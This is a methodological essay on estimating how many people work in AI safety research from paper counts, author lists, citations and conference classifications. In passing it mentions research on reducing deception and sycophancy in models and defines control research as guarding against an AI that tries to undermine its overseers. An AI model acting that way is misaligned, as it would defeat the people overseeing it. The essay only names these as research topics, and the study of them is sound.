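Suppose an analyst collects 100 papers on AI safety. Ninety-nine have five authors each, and the hundredth is a model report with 3,295 authors, included because it has a chapter on safety tests. The average number of authors per paper is 37.9 with the report and five without it. The median is five either way, so it is the better figure to quote whenever a collection might include model reports.

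Using the median doesn't help when counting distinct authors. Suppose the 99 ordinary papers have 400 distinct authors, 60% of those authors work in the field, and they make up half of its members. The field then has 400 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 480 people, by the formula H = A × q / p. The report adds 3,295 authors who aren't on the other papers. If the analyst keeps the old rates, the estimate rises to 3,695 × 0.6 / 0.5 = 4,434 people.

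The field hasn't grown, so both rates have to change. If 50 of the report's authors work on safety, 290 of the 3,695 authors are now members of the field, and q falls to about 7.8%. Those 290 are 60% of the field's 480 members, so p rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Correcting both rates gives an estimate of 480 again. Correcting only q gives 580, which is 21% too high.

Even with the right method, including the Gemini 2.5 report makes the estimate less reliable. To find q, an analyst would usually look up a random sample of authors. In a sample of 100 drawn from all 3,695 names, about eight would work in the field, and the typical sampling error would be about a third of the estimate, compared with about 8% for a sample of the same size from the 400 ordinary authors. It is therefore better to leave model reports out of the pool, use a coverage rate that also excludes them, and look for the companies'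 safety staff in other ways. A later section examines a 200-paper collection with 1,815 authors in total, little more than half as many as the Gemini 2.5 report.

Counting papers by organisation avoids this distortion. If all 3,295 authors work for Google, the report adds one paper to Google's total under full, fractional or lead-organisation counting.

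## Papers and citations credited to AI safety organisations

Counting papers by organisation keeps one report with 3,295 authors from dominating a total, and anyone can do it from public records. *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database* (Riedel and Deibel, December 2020) lists research on the safety of "transformative" AI (AI powerful enough to reshape society), partly to help donors compare what organisations have produced before funding them. Riedel and Deibel didn't try to estimate staff numbers, and their notes point to several reasons why an organisation's paper count can be a misleading measure of its size.

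### Which papers went to which organisation

Riedel and Deibel analysed about 360 of the roughly 930 items on the list. These were formal research (journal articles, conference papers, books, white papers and manuscripts) from 2016 to 2020, connected with at least one of 17 organisations that worked on AI safety, including OpenAI, DeepMind, university centres and independent institutes. The other 570 or so items were older, came from elsewhere, or were blog posts and similar web content, and the list covered such items too patchily for analysis.

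Riedel and Deibel counted a paper only if concern about transformative AI had motivated it. They left out papers that would probably have been written anyway, a test they admit is subjective. They then separated technical safety from "meta" safety, which covers forecasting, governance and strategy.

Riedel and Deibel connected a paper with an organisation if an author listed the organisation as an affiliation or the paper acknowledged funding from it. In a few cases they relied on the organisation's own statement about whether it had supported the author. If several organisations qualified, Riedel and Deibel split the credit equally. They doubted that the organisations had contributed equally, but finding out who had done what would have taken too much work.

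Under these rules, an organisation's total can include work by people it never employed. If a university researcher acknowledges a grant from a safety institute, the institute gets credit for the paper. Papers credited to AI Safety Camp, a programme where people early in their careers try out research, came from participants in temporary projects. Estimating the organisation's staff from those papers would wrongly count these participants as employees.

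### Organisations with more people than papers

Other organisations looked smaller than they were. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) no longer published its research by default. Apart from some blog posts, its only 2020 entries in the database were papers that appeared in a journal or at a conference that year but had been released as preprints several years earlier. These papers are evidence of who worked at MIRI when the preprints appeared, but little evidence of who worked there in 2020.

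The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) supports researchers but doesn't require them to acknowledge it, so an outsider can link only some of their papers to BERI. AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, published much of its work on a blog and a public wiki. Riedel and Deibel included only its featured articles.

An analyst can fill some of these gaps. AI Impacts' pages are public, and BERI could supply a list of the people it supports. Almost all the organisations answered when Riedel and Deibel asked about missing papers. MIRI's unpublished research is harder to account for because outsiders have nothing to count.

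### The apparent drop in 2020

Riedel and Deibel's counts of technical safety research changed in different directions between 2019 and 2020, depending on what they included.

| Technical safety research | 2019 | 2020 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal papers from the 17 organisations | 73 | 50 | −32% |
| Formal papers from all organisations | 92 | 82 | −11% |
| With web content included | 125 | 161 | +29% |

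The database post is somewhat unclear about whether the last row counts only web items, but the total rises either way.

If output per person were constant, the first row would mean that the 17 organisations lost about a third of their technical staff in a year, and the last row would mean that staff grew by more than a quarter. Riedel and Deibel drew neither conclusion. They couldn't explain the drop, and because of it they were unwilling to chart individual organisations over time.

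They considered several explanations for the drop. The pandemic might have reduced output, but meta-safety papers didn't fall. Most of the drop was in technical conference papers, while meta-safety conference papers increased. Organisations might not yet have heard about their researchers' latest papers, but that should have affected both kinds of research. Work may also have moved outside the 17 organisations, where formal technical papers rose from 19 to 32, although the search for those was less thorough.

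Their dating method probably raised the 2020 figure. They dated a preprint by its first appearance but changed the date if a journal or conference later published it, so the count for 2020, the latest year, includes some older work. For example, they counted "Cheating Death in Damascus", a decision theory paper available since at least 2017, as a 2020 paper.

The rise in web content is weak evidence of growth, because a typical blog post contains less research than a typical paper, and Riedel and Deibel call their selection of posts "very haphazard". They also warn that measuring research by papers or citations has "massive" drawbacks.

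### Splitting credit by author

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) divided credit according to the number of authors at each organisation. It compared five AI companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with six leading American universities, using safety and reliability papers from January 2020 to March 2025. Dividing the credit reduced the academic count from 795 papers to 438 and the corporate count from 383 to 255.

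Both totals fell because many authors worked at other institutions. The university total dropped to 55% of its original count and the company total to 67%, so the university total went from 2.1 times the company total to 1.7 times.

These totals cover a different field from the 2020 database. Strauss and colleagues included research on bias, privacy and the general testing of language models, much of which people would do even if they had no concern about transformative AI. They selected papers using keywords and a language model, without judging each author's motives.

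The data also covers some companies better than others. OpenAlex, the open database that supplied most of the papers, had none from Anthropic. Strauss and colleagues therefore collected research from Anthropic's and OpenAI's websites, including research blog posts. They didn't do the same for Meta, so a post could count as a paper for Anthropic but not for Meta.

Companies can also change their publication policies. Strauss and colleagues found some evidence that the number of generative AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. They cite a Financial Times report that the company may be holding back research for competitive reasons, and also point to its move from pure research towards products. Either change could reduce the number of papers without anyone leaving.

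### Why citations are a worse guide to size

Counting citations instead of papers changes the ranking. In safety and reliability research, Google DeepMind was the only company with more papers than every university in the study. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for this research than any of the universities. The totals for all generative AI research, again divided by author, show how much the two measures can differ.

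| Institution | Papers | Citations | Citations per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | 969 | 69,453 | 72 |
| OpenAI | 64 | 17,709 | 278 |
| Anthropic | 62 | 8,127 | 131 |
| Stanford | 828 | 19,701 | 24 |
| Carnegie Mellon | 878 | 17,030 | 19 |
| New York University | 411 | 7,136 | 17 |

Estimating staff size from papers would make Carnegie Mellon's research staff appear almost 14 times as large as OpenAI's, but using citations would make it appear slightly smaller than OpenAI's. OpenAI has more than twice as many citations as Anthropic, with almost the same number of papers.

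A few papers can account for much of an organisation's total. Strauss and colleagues note that their data seem to be missing one OpenAI paper with 13,000 citations, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*. Adding it would raise OpenAI's papers from 64 to 65 and its citations from 17,709 to about 30,700, so an estimate of staff based on citations would rise by 73%.

Citations also take years to build up. If a group doubled its staff last year, few people have had time to cite its newest papers, so its citation total mostly reflects its work when it was smaller. For this reason, Riedel and Deibel didn't plot citations by year. Comparing papers of the same age would help, but they note that an article that spent three years as a preprint has had longer to collect citations than its publication date suggests.

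Groups can also cite their own papers, and the number of possible self-citations grows faster than the number of papers. If every paper cited all the group's earlier ones, ten papers would produce 45 self-citations and 20 papers would produce 190. Real groups cite more selectively, but a group with twice as many papers can still have more than twice as many self-citations. Removing self-citations would fix this problem but not the others.

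Citation counts depend partly on topic because some subjects have a much larger audience. Riedel and Deibel found that papers at the edge of AI safety, such as those on self-driving cars or on how neural networks work internally, could dominate their citation rankings because people outside the field also read them. Two teams of ten could have very different citation totals because one works on a more popular problem.

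Even after allowing for topic, Strauss and colleagues estimated that a corporate paper had up to about a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with 2% or less for an academic paper. Company papers may attract attention because of the products they describe or the resources behind them, reasons that have little to do with how many people wrote them.

### Resources that no author list shows

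A laboratory with thousands of graphics processors can run far more experiments than one with a handful, even if each has ten researchers. The engineers who keep the machines running and write software that many teams share may not be named as authors on any of the resulting papers. By 2026, some laboratories also used AI agents, programs that carry out long tasks with little human help, to do part of the research.

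*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes an Anthropic experiment in which teams of five agents, all running on the company's Claude Opus 4.8, tried to reduce one fault at a time in smaller language models. The ten faults included deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote it up as a short paper, tested it and tried again, for up to 48 hours.

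The agents produced 1,601 methods across all the runs. Each method could train for up to about half an hour on one high-end graphics processor, so the training alone could have taken about 800 processor-hours. A publication database would record one paper with three authors. It would omit the agents, the processors, the engineers who built and ran Claude, and 28 experienced safety researchers whom Chen and colleagues paid $150 an hour to supply ideas for comparison.

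An agent cost about $4 an hour, excluding the processors it used to train models. Five agents running for 48 hours would cost $960, about as much as a human researcher earned in six and a half hours. For all seven faults on which people supplied ideas, the best agent method beat the best human idea, after 6.4 hours on average.

This comparison doesn't show that five agents are equal to five researchers. Only the agents could revise a method after seeing its score, and their result was the best of about 150 attempts. People also built the system and chose the tests. Many of the 1,601 methods were variations on one idea, and 98% of those for sycophancy used the same basic approach. Counting each write-up as a paper would therefore greatly overstate the amount of research.

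Anthropic reported in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) that Claude "led" 26% of AI research and development across the company in August, up from less than 1% in February. Raj explains in *AI is now building AI* that "leads" means an AI does most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. In more than 90% of the work, AI either led or did large parts under close human direction. Claude was not fully autonomous in any area Anthropic measured.

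In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. This figure is Anthropic's own and covers research and engineering in general, so it doesn't show how many agents worked on safety. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, the company based its measure of AI-led work on internal records such as Slack messages, so an outsider with only the papers couldn't reproduce it.

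Anthropic also said that about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety during a sample week in July. For research driven by AI, the share was about 12%. The company warned that safety research can take a lot of people's time without needing much computing power, so the 6% may not match the share of researchers who work on safety. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* adds that Anthropic classed work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally, which lowers the safety share.

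### How much more one person can produce

To estimate the number of researchers from the number of papers, an analyst needs to know how much AI tools have raised each person's output. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Scripps News, November 2026) reported METR's conclusion that the company was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. But this doesn't show how much each person's output rose, since a company can also speed up by hiring or by buying more computing power.

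METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), defended the redactions, saying the details could help other companies speed up. He agreed that AI was making research faster but said it was hard to tell by exactly how much.

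Estimates of how individual productivity affects overall progress differ widely. Anthropic estimated that doubling its overall progress would take a productivity gain about ten times the one it had observed. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research puts this gain at about a 40-fold speed-up in labour, if that is what Anthropic means by productivity, but guesses that a fivefold speed-up would be enough. A doubling in pace could therefore imply a gain per person of five times or 40 times.

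Writing code faster also helps only until another step holds up the work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that Anthropic's new constraint is the time people need to review code. If agents did half of a project ten times as fast and the other half took as long as before, the project would take 55% of its original time, and output would rise to about 1.8 times its original level.

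### Dividing papers by papers per person

Suppose a company has 100 safety researchers who together publish 50 papers a year. An analyst who knows the rate of 0.5 papers per person divides 50 by 0.5 and correctly gets 100 researchers. Then AI agents double what each researcher produces. If the company publishes everything, the same calculation gives 200 researchers. If it publishes half, the answer is 100 again, and the analyst has no sign that anything has changed. If it publishes a fifth, the answer is 40.

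Outsiders rarely know how many papers a company publishes per researcher, so they have to borrow a rate from a group whose size is known. Strauss and colleagues credit OpenAI with 64 papers, or about 12 a year. A borrowed rate of 0.5 papers per person per year gives an estimate of 24 researchers, and a rate of 0.05 gives 244. The lower rate might suit a company that publishes little, but there is no way to tell from the papers which rate is right. Because the 64 papers are a fractional total, the borrowed rate also has to come from fractional counting. A rate based on full counting would make the group look too small.

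A count of distinct authors changes less with output than a count of papers does, because someone who writes twice as many papers still counts once. Suppose papers are distributed at random among a group's members. About 63% of members will appear at least once if they average one paper each, and about 86% if they average two. Doubling the output therefore raises the number of distinct authors by 37%. An analyst who still assumed 63% coverage would overestimate the group's size by 37%, compared with 100% for an estimate based on the number of papers.

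Neither method works for research that stays private. If an organisation publishes nothing, there are no authors to count, and dividing zero papers by any publication rate gives zero people. Its size has to come from a staff list or from the organisation itself.

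## AI safety papers at three machine learning conferences

An analyst who starts from conference papers can find researchers whom a list of organisations would miss, because anyone can submit a paper. Three annual conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, publish much of the most prominent research in machine learning and accept between 20% and 30% of submissions. The AI Safety Research Tracker covers all 55,794 papers that these conferences accepted from 2019 to mid-2026 and classes 2,328 of them (4.2%) as AI safety. *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, introduces the dataset.

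### How a language model sorted the papers

The Tracker's developers had a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read the title and abstract of every paper and choose one of four classes:

- AI safety, which covers the most advanced models and misalignment (AI systems pursuing goals that people didn't intend)
- truthfulness, reliability and explainability
- ethics and fairness
- general capabilities

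A paper on why chatbots make false statements belongs in the truthfulness class, and one on biased hiring software in the ethics class. The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and scored it on a seven-point scale for how central safety was to the work. The totals don't use this score, so a paper that is only partly about safety counts as much as any other safety paper.

| Year | Share classed as safety | Papers classed as safety | All papers accepted |
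|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The number of safety papers grew 111-fold from 2019 to 2026, partly because the conferences grew. They accepted more than four times as many papers in 2026 as in 2019, even without NeurIPS. The share of papers about safety grew about 25-fold. Both multiples depend on the 2019 count of nine safety papers. If the model missed another nine that year, the share grew only about 12-fold.

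The Tracker's developers revised the prompt until they thought the classification was fair, and they published the prompt along with the model's reasoning for each safety paper. Anyone can therefore dispute a particular label, but the Tracker's post gives no accuracy figures and doesn't compare a sample of labels with human judgments, so the error rate is unknown.

Even a low error rate would matter, because so few of the papers are about safety. If the model wrongly added papers to the safety class equal in number to 1% of the 53,466 in the other classes, that would be about 535 papers, nearly a quarter of the safety total. In 2019, the model put only nine of 2,701 papers in the safety class, so it can't have wrongly included more than 0.33% that year. Recent papers are probably harder to sort, because far more of them are about language models, and ordinary work on these models often uses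 words such as "alignment".

### Two rankings of the same papers

To find out who was behind the safety papers, the developers ran a second pass over the full texts of about 2,300 of them. A program searched the opening pages and acknowledgements for names on a list of safety organisations, fellowship programmes and funders. A language model then classified each name as an author's affiliation, an acknowledgement or a passing mention, and chose the organisation that seemed to have led the work. About 600 papers had a verified link to a name on the list.

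The ranking by lead organisation is very different from the ranking by full counting, which credits an organisation with every paper that has at least one author from it.

| Organisation | Papers led | Papers with any affiliated author |
|---|---|---|
| MATS | 48 | Not given |
| Mila | 46 | Not given |
| Google DeepMind | 42 | 107 |
| OpenAI | 42 or fewer | 74 |
| Anthropic | 42 or fewer | 51 |

Google DeepMind's total falls from 107 papers to 42 when the count includes only papers it led. The developers explain that company researchers often co-author and mentor work led elsewhere.

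The 107 papers are better than the 42 for a headcount of DeepMind employees, because the 42 would miss anyone who appeared only on papers led by others. The analyst would count only the authors who gave DeepMind as their affiliation.

MATS, which tops the first ranking, is a fellowship programme in which people new to AI safety spend a few months doing research with an experienced mentor. The Tracker counts a fellowship programme as a paper's host even if the authors mention it only in the acknowledgements. A search of affiliations would miss papers on which a fellow lists a university as their affiliation and only thanks MATS.

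But the 48 papers are weak evidence of how many people are at MATS at any one time. Fellows may have left by the time a conference accepts their work, their mentors may work for AI companies, and the programme's permanent staff may not be authors. The same problem arose with AI Safety Camp in the 2020 bibliographic database. An analyst counting fellows should look up where each one works on the date of the headcount, then count the person once, under that employer.

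The developers deliberately let the model be laxer when it assigned lead credit to organisations other than companies. Mila, an AI research institute in Montreal, therefore got credit for leading some papers that its members had only co-authored or mentored, while Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not get lead credit for such papers. Mila is only four papers ahead of Google DeepMind, so this difference could easily account for its lead.

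The developers estimate that they missed about 10% of affiliations. The search covered first-page affiliations and the first part of the acknowledgements, so it could miss a mentor thanked deep in an appendix. These omissions probably affect fellowships and mentors more than employers, because an employer's name usually appears on the first page.

A funder named in a paper's acknowledgements also counts as a link. Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, is acknowledged in 120 papers. The next most common philanthropic funders are the Long-Term Future Fund, with 10, and the Future of Life Institute, with 8. A university professor with one of these grants doesn't work for the funder and may not work for any safety organisation, so the 600 linked papers include some by people whom a count of each organisation's staff would miss. The figures miss grants that authors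 don't acknowledge, and they would miss others if the list didn't include both a funder's old and new names.

### Papers with no known link

Five of the nine safety papers from 2019 had a link to a safety organisation or funder on the list. In 2026, 150 (16%) of the 954 papers whose full text the developers could retrieve had one. The totals in the Tracker's post imply a steeper fall than the "slightly shrinking" share it describes. If about 600 papers from all years had a link, about 450 of the 1,329 papers from before 2026 did, or roughly a third.

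Gaps in the search can't explain most of this. The other 45 safety papers from 2026 were missing because their titles had changed. Even if all of them had a link, the share would be 195 of 999, or 20%. Correcting for the estimated 10% of affiliations that were missed would raise the number of papers with a link from 150 to about 167, or 17.5%. The list of safety groups is a bigger source of uncertainty, because links to a group the developers hadn't heard of would not be counted.

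The developers conclude that most of the growth comes from researchers outside the dedicated safety organisations. If they are right, a headcount based on those organisations' staff lists omits a large part of the field. In 2026, 804 papers had no link to those organisations. If each added just two authors who appeared on no other safety paper that year, that would be about 1,600 people, more than the 2025 estimate of about 1,100 full-time equivalents for the whole field. The full-time equivalent of those 1,600 people would be lower, since someone with one safety paper a year may spend most of their time on other subjects.

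Another possibility is that the safety class includes work that the organisations on the list wouldn't call safety. Interpretability, the study of how a model's internal workings produce its output, is the largest subdomain, with 657 papers. People can study it out of scientific curiosity, with no particular concern about dangerous AI. Alignment training is next, with 457 papers, and companies also have commercial reasons to want models that follow instructions. The developers acknowledge that the collection can include papers on narrow topics only vaguely relevant to realistic risks. They considered scoring papers for relevance to existential risk, but found that language models judged this poorly and people's judgments sometimes conflicted.

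Both explanations are probably partly right. The safety class already excludes most work on fairness and ordinary reliability, so it seems unlikely that all 804 papers are there by mistake. But the 2020 database would have excluded any paper that people would have written even without concern about transformative AI, and the Tracker has no such test. Comparing the centrality scores of the 150 linked papers with those of the other 804 would help show how much of the difference comes from the definition. Similar scores would greatly strengthen the case for a large body of safety researchers outside the known organisations.

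### Narrower and wider definitions

A second classification of conference papers gives similar totals. Silva and Oduro (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, studied 69,290 papers accepted from 2020 to 2025 by ten conferences, including the Tracker's three and others on AI, language processing and ethics. They first identified the safety papers, then checked whether these addressed harm to Black communities (none named any).

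The count used a narrow definition of AI safety, drawn from AI companies' safety frameworks and the field's own research agendas. It covers work on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems against misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk. A language model first selected every paper that might qualify, 3,172 in all. A second model then classified each paper by whether safety was a side note, one of several equal goals or the main goal. Removing the papers where safety was a side note left 2,182, or 69% of the 3,172.

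On this count, safety papers rose from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025. The Tracker's figures for the same years are 0.7% and 6.1%. Over all six years, the share is 3.1% on this count and 3.2% in the Tracker. Both projects used DeepSeek models, almost the same four classes, and only titles and abstracts, so they would probably make many of the same mistakes. This makes their agreement weaker evidence that the figures are accurate.

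Silva and Oduro tested their labels by having Gemma 4, a model from a different family, repeat both stages on samples of papers. Its labels matched the originals on 98% of papers when deciding whether to keep a paper as either safety or ethics, and on 85% when deciding whether that concern was more than a side note. Most papers passed the second stage, so the models would often have agreed there by chance. Cohen's kappa for that stage, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was only 0.46.

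One of the two researchers then read the papers on which the models disagreed. In 18 of the 30 disagreements at the first stage, the study had kept a paper that the researcher would have dropped, and in none had it dropped one that the researcher would have kept. At the second stage, the researcher agreed with the study's label in 29 of 34 cases. The first stage alone therefore tends to count too many papers, and the second removes some of the excess. Nobody checked the papers on which both models agreed, so any mistakes the models shared would remain.

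The choice of definition changes the total far more than these errors do. Silva and Oduro compared their labels with those in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (Roytburg and Miller, 2025), which uses a broader definition that includes robustness, uncertainty and verification. Of the 1,882 papers that were in both collections and that Roytburg and Miller classed as safety, Silva and Oduro classed only 27% as safety, 31% as reliability, 32% as general machine learning and 10% as ethics.

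To count a narrow field from a broad collection of papers, an analyst needs a low membership rate, q, in the headcount formula. If authors divide between the classes in the same proportions as papers, an analyst counting only researchers who fit the narrow definition would need a q of about 0.27 for the 1,882 papers. Treating every author as a member would give an estimate 3.7 times too high.

There are still good arguments for a broad definition. In *AI Safety for Everyone*, Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025) argue that defining the field by existential risk leaves out people who work on making AI safe for other reasons. They found 2,783 candidate papers by searching two databases of mostly peer-reviewed research for papers on AI with words such as "safe", "robust" or "align", and by following citations from 11 influential papers. After reading the candidates, they kept 383 whose stated motivation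 included a clear need for safe AI and whose findings applied beyond one narrow use. The largest group dealt with noisy data and outliers, which the Tracker would mostly class as reliability.

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a project at Georgetown University, uses a much broader definition. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* defines AI safety research as work to ensure that AI systems do what their makers intend, with few harmful side effects, in real-world use. This definition includes robustness, explainability, bias, alignment, monitoring and some work on governance. A method for making a self-driving car recognise a damaged road sign could count, as could one for removing bias from a credit score.

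ETO's definition is broader than the narrow ones, but it normally excludes research agendas and is less likely to include policy research, although people at safety organisations write both. Switching from a narrow definition to ETO's therefore adds many people and removes a few.

For 2019 to 2024, ETO found 11,829 English-language safety articles with at least one author at an American organisation. These were 21% of the worldwide total, which would therefore be about 56,000. The Tracker has 585 safety papers for the same years, so ETO's total is almost 100 times as large. The difference is due partly to how safety is defined and partly to coverage, since ETO searched journals, conferences and preprint servers across all of AI research, while the Tracker covers three conferences.

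| Source | Definition | Where the papers came from | Years | Safety papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Tracker | Narrow | Three conferences | 2019 to mid-2026 | 2,328 |
| Silva and Oduro | Narrow | Ten conferences | 2020–2025 | 2,182 |
| Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh | Broad | Two databases and a citation search | Up to November 2023 | 383 |
| ETO | Broad | English-language articles, including preprints | 2019–2024 | About 56,000 |

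Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh have the smallest total despite their broad definition, because they read the papers themselves and rejected most of what their search found.

A broad definition can also change which organisations lead the ranking. Carnegie Mellon University has the most articles in ETO's data, with 646. Among companies, Microsoft has 326, IBM 241 and Robert Bosch, which makes car parts and industrial equipment, 93. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the top ten companies, the tenth of which has only 76 articles. Estimating the size of safety teams from these figures would therefore make Bosch's team appear larger than Anthropic's.

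ETO's *Documentation* gives the accuracy figures that the Tracker lacks. ETO staff labelled 2,806 articles by hand to develop and test a classifier. In the test, 73.1% of the articles it labelled as safety were about safety, and it found 79.8% of the true safety articles. If those rates held for the whole collection, the total would be only about 9% too high, because omissions would offset most of the wrong inclusions. A headcount of researchers would still have to exclude the people who wrote the wrongly included articles, which would be more than a quarter of those labelled as safety.

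The rates may not hold for the whole collection, because the labelled articles came from a set that ETO chose for its possible relevance to safety. The definition was also hard to apply. Other researchers who independently labelled 256 of the same articles agreed with the original labels only 75% of the time, so a classifier trained on such labels can't reliably determine which borderline articles count as safety research.

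Changes in affiliation records can also move the figures. ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* reported about 45,000 safety articles for 2018 to 2023, 30% of them with an American author. That is about 13,500 articles, more than the 11,829 in the later data for 2019 to 2024. Replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the American total, since American output grew by 66% between 2019 and 2024, so the fall must come at least partly from revisions to the data. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate affiliation records, which are a likely cause. The drop in the American share from 30% to 21% therefore partly reflects revised data, and not only American researchers losing ground.

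In the newer data, China's output grew by 365% between 2019 and 2024, from a smaller base. The definition is broad, but this somewhat supports the idea that much of the recent growth is outside the best-known safety organisations, many of which are American or British. ETO's figures probably understate China's contribution, because they cover only articles with English titles and abstracts.

### Work that doesn't reach the conferences

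The Tracker omits workshop papers, preprints, company reports and forum posts. Its developers say much AI safety research appears in these forms, and they recommend using the data to see how safety fits into machine learning research, not to study the whole field. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh give a similar warning about their own review. Safety research often appears first on preprint servers, and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum are central to some parts of the field.

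The totals for 2020 show roughly how large the gap is. The Tracker has 26 safety papers. The 2020 database, despite its stricter test of motivation, has 82 formal papers on technical safety, or 161 items including web content. The gap may have changed since then, because safety papers have become much more common at the conferences.

Some of the missing work appeared at other conferences. Silva and Oduro found 2,182 safety papers at ten conferences from 2020 to 2025, while the Tracker has 1,320 at three of them for the same years. If the two projects used the same criteria for safety papers, about 860 papers, or two-fifths of the total, appeared at the other seven. Only 63 were at the three ethics conferences, so most of the rest would be at AAAI (a general AI conference) and the language-processing conferences. Searching those too would be an easy way to find more safety researchers.

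The count also leaves out rejected papers. If safety papers have the same 20% to 30% chance of acceptance as other papers, the 999 accepted in 2026 came from about 3,300 to 5,000 submissions. Some of these were resubmissions, since researchers often revise a rejected paper and send it to the next conference. Still, a full-time safety researcher whose only paper of the year was rejected would be missing from the author list.

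Searching more places only partly solves the problem. Arb Research tried to include early-stage work in its *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), but acknowledges that it mostly captured research that people could already write up as a paper. Someone who spends a year developing an idea that isn't ready to publish will be hard to find in any of these collections.

Coverage also varies by subject. Of the Tracker's 2,328 safety papers, only nine are about control, the study of how to use an AI system safely even if it tries to undermine its overseers. Five are about model organisms, models that researchers deliberately train to have a fault so they can study it. If researchers in these areas mostly publish elsewhere, the three conferences cover a much smaller share of them than of interpretability researchers. Dividing the number of authors in every subdomain by the same coverage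 rate would then make control look much smaller relative to interpretability than it is.

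## From author names to researchers in a 200-paper collection

Another way to build a list of authors is to pick a field's most important papers by hand. Two doctoral students in the social sciences at Columbia University did this to study who works with whom in AI safety. Their collection has 200 papers from 2015 to 2025, with 1,815 distinct authors at 363 institutions. The 1,815 could be used as A in the formula H = A × q / p, but only if each name stands for one person. Many of those people may also no longer work in the field.

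### A hand-picked canon

The students wanted the papers that people in the field consider canonical. They started from landmark papers and found more by following X, LessWrong and the Alignment Forum and by searching Google Scholar for prominent researchers. They then checked the collection against four expert reading lists: LessWrong's "Best Of" posts on AI safety, the recommended materials of CHAI (a research centre at Berkeley), Boaz Barak's AI safety syllabus at Harvard, and the references in a textbook by Dan Hendrycks.

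The students posted their first results on LessWrong and asked for corrections. One commenter thought 200 papers far too few, since MATS alone had contributed to about 185. The commenter guessed that adding the papers listed on the websites of MATS and similar fellowship programmes would bring the total to 400 or 500. Another pointed out that what counts as canon depends on which reading lists are chosen, and that about 5,000 papers cite *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, one of the 200. The students agreed that a larger collection would be an important check. They had avoided selecting papers by keyword because they feared it would distort the picture of such a fragmented field.

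For a headcount, the small size of the collection means a low coverage rate, p, and nobody has measured it for these 200 papers.

Affiliations cause a separate problem, which affects counts by institution but not the total of 1,815. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had the most papers, but universities held the most central positions in the network. One commenter suggested that fellowship programmes might partly explain this, because they borrow mentors from other institutions. The students agreed that the universities' centrality might be an artefact and added that fellows might list their graduate programmes as their affiliation. Just under 10% of the authors had different affiliations on different papers, so adding up the authors at all 363 institutions would count up to about 180 people more than once.

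### Long author lists and the 1,815

The students' network links every pair of people who wrote a paper together. A paper with five authors has 10 pairs and a paper with 101 authors has 5,050, so without a correction, a few papers with many authors would account for most of the links. The students therefore weighted each link by 1/√(n − 1), where n is the paper's number of authors, which gives 1/2 for the five-author paper and 1/10 for the 101-author paper.

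The longer paper still has far more total weight, 505 against 5. Dividing by n − 1 instead would reduce the totals to 50.5 and 2.5, and every author would get a total weight of 1 from each of their papers, however long the author list.

Neither weighting changes the number of distinct authors. The collection has 9.1 distinct authors per paper, which is high enough to suggest a few long author lists supply many of the names. One report with as many authors as Meta's Llama 3 report (557) would account for 31% of the total and leave an average of 6.3 per remaining paper. The students published their list of papers, so an analyst can sort it by number of authors and exclude the company reports before estimating q.

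### A collection 32 times as large

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller started with 102,329 papers from 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They kept papers that matched at least one of 216 keywords, then had a language model remove those whose main topic was neither safety nor ethics. This left 6,442 papers with 20,690 distinct authors, or 3.2 distinct authors per paper. That is 32 times as many papers as in the students' collection but only 11 times as many authors.

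The third row of this table comes from subtracting the fourth row from the second.

| | Safety only | Ethics only | Mixed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Papers | 2,874 | 2,959 | 609 | 6,442 |
| Authors | 9,634 | 7,264 | 3,792 | 20,690 |
| Authors with one paper | 8,401 | 6,261 | 1,464 | 16,126 |
| Authors with two or more papers | 1,233 | 1,003 | 2,328 | 4,564 |

A paper is "mixed" if it matches keywords from both lists, and an author is "mixed" if their papers together do. The more people publish, the more likely they are to be mixed. In this collection, 9% of authors with one paper are mixed, compared with 51% of those with two or more. For example, a researcher with nine papers on safety and a tenth that mentions "algorithmic bias" would be mixed.

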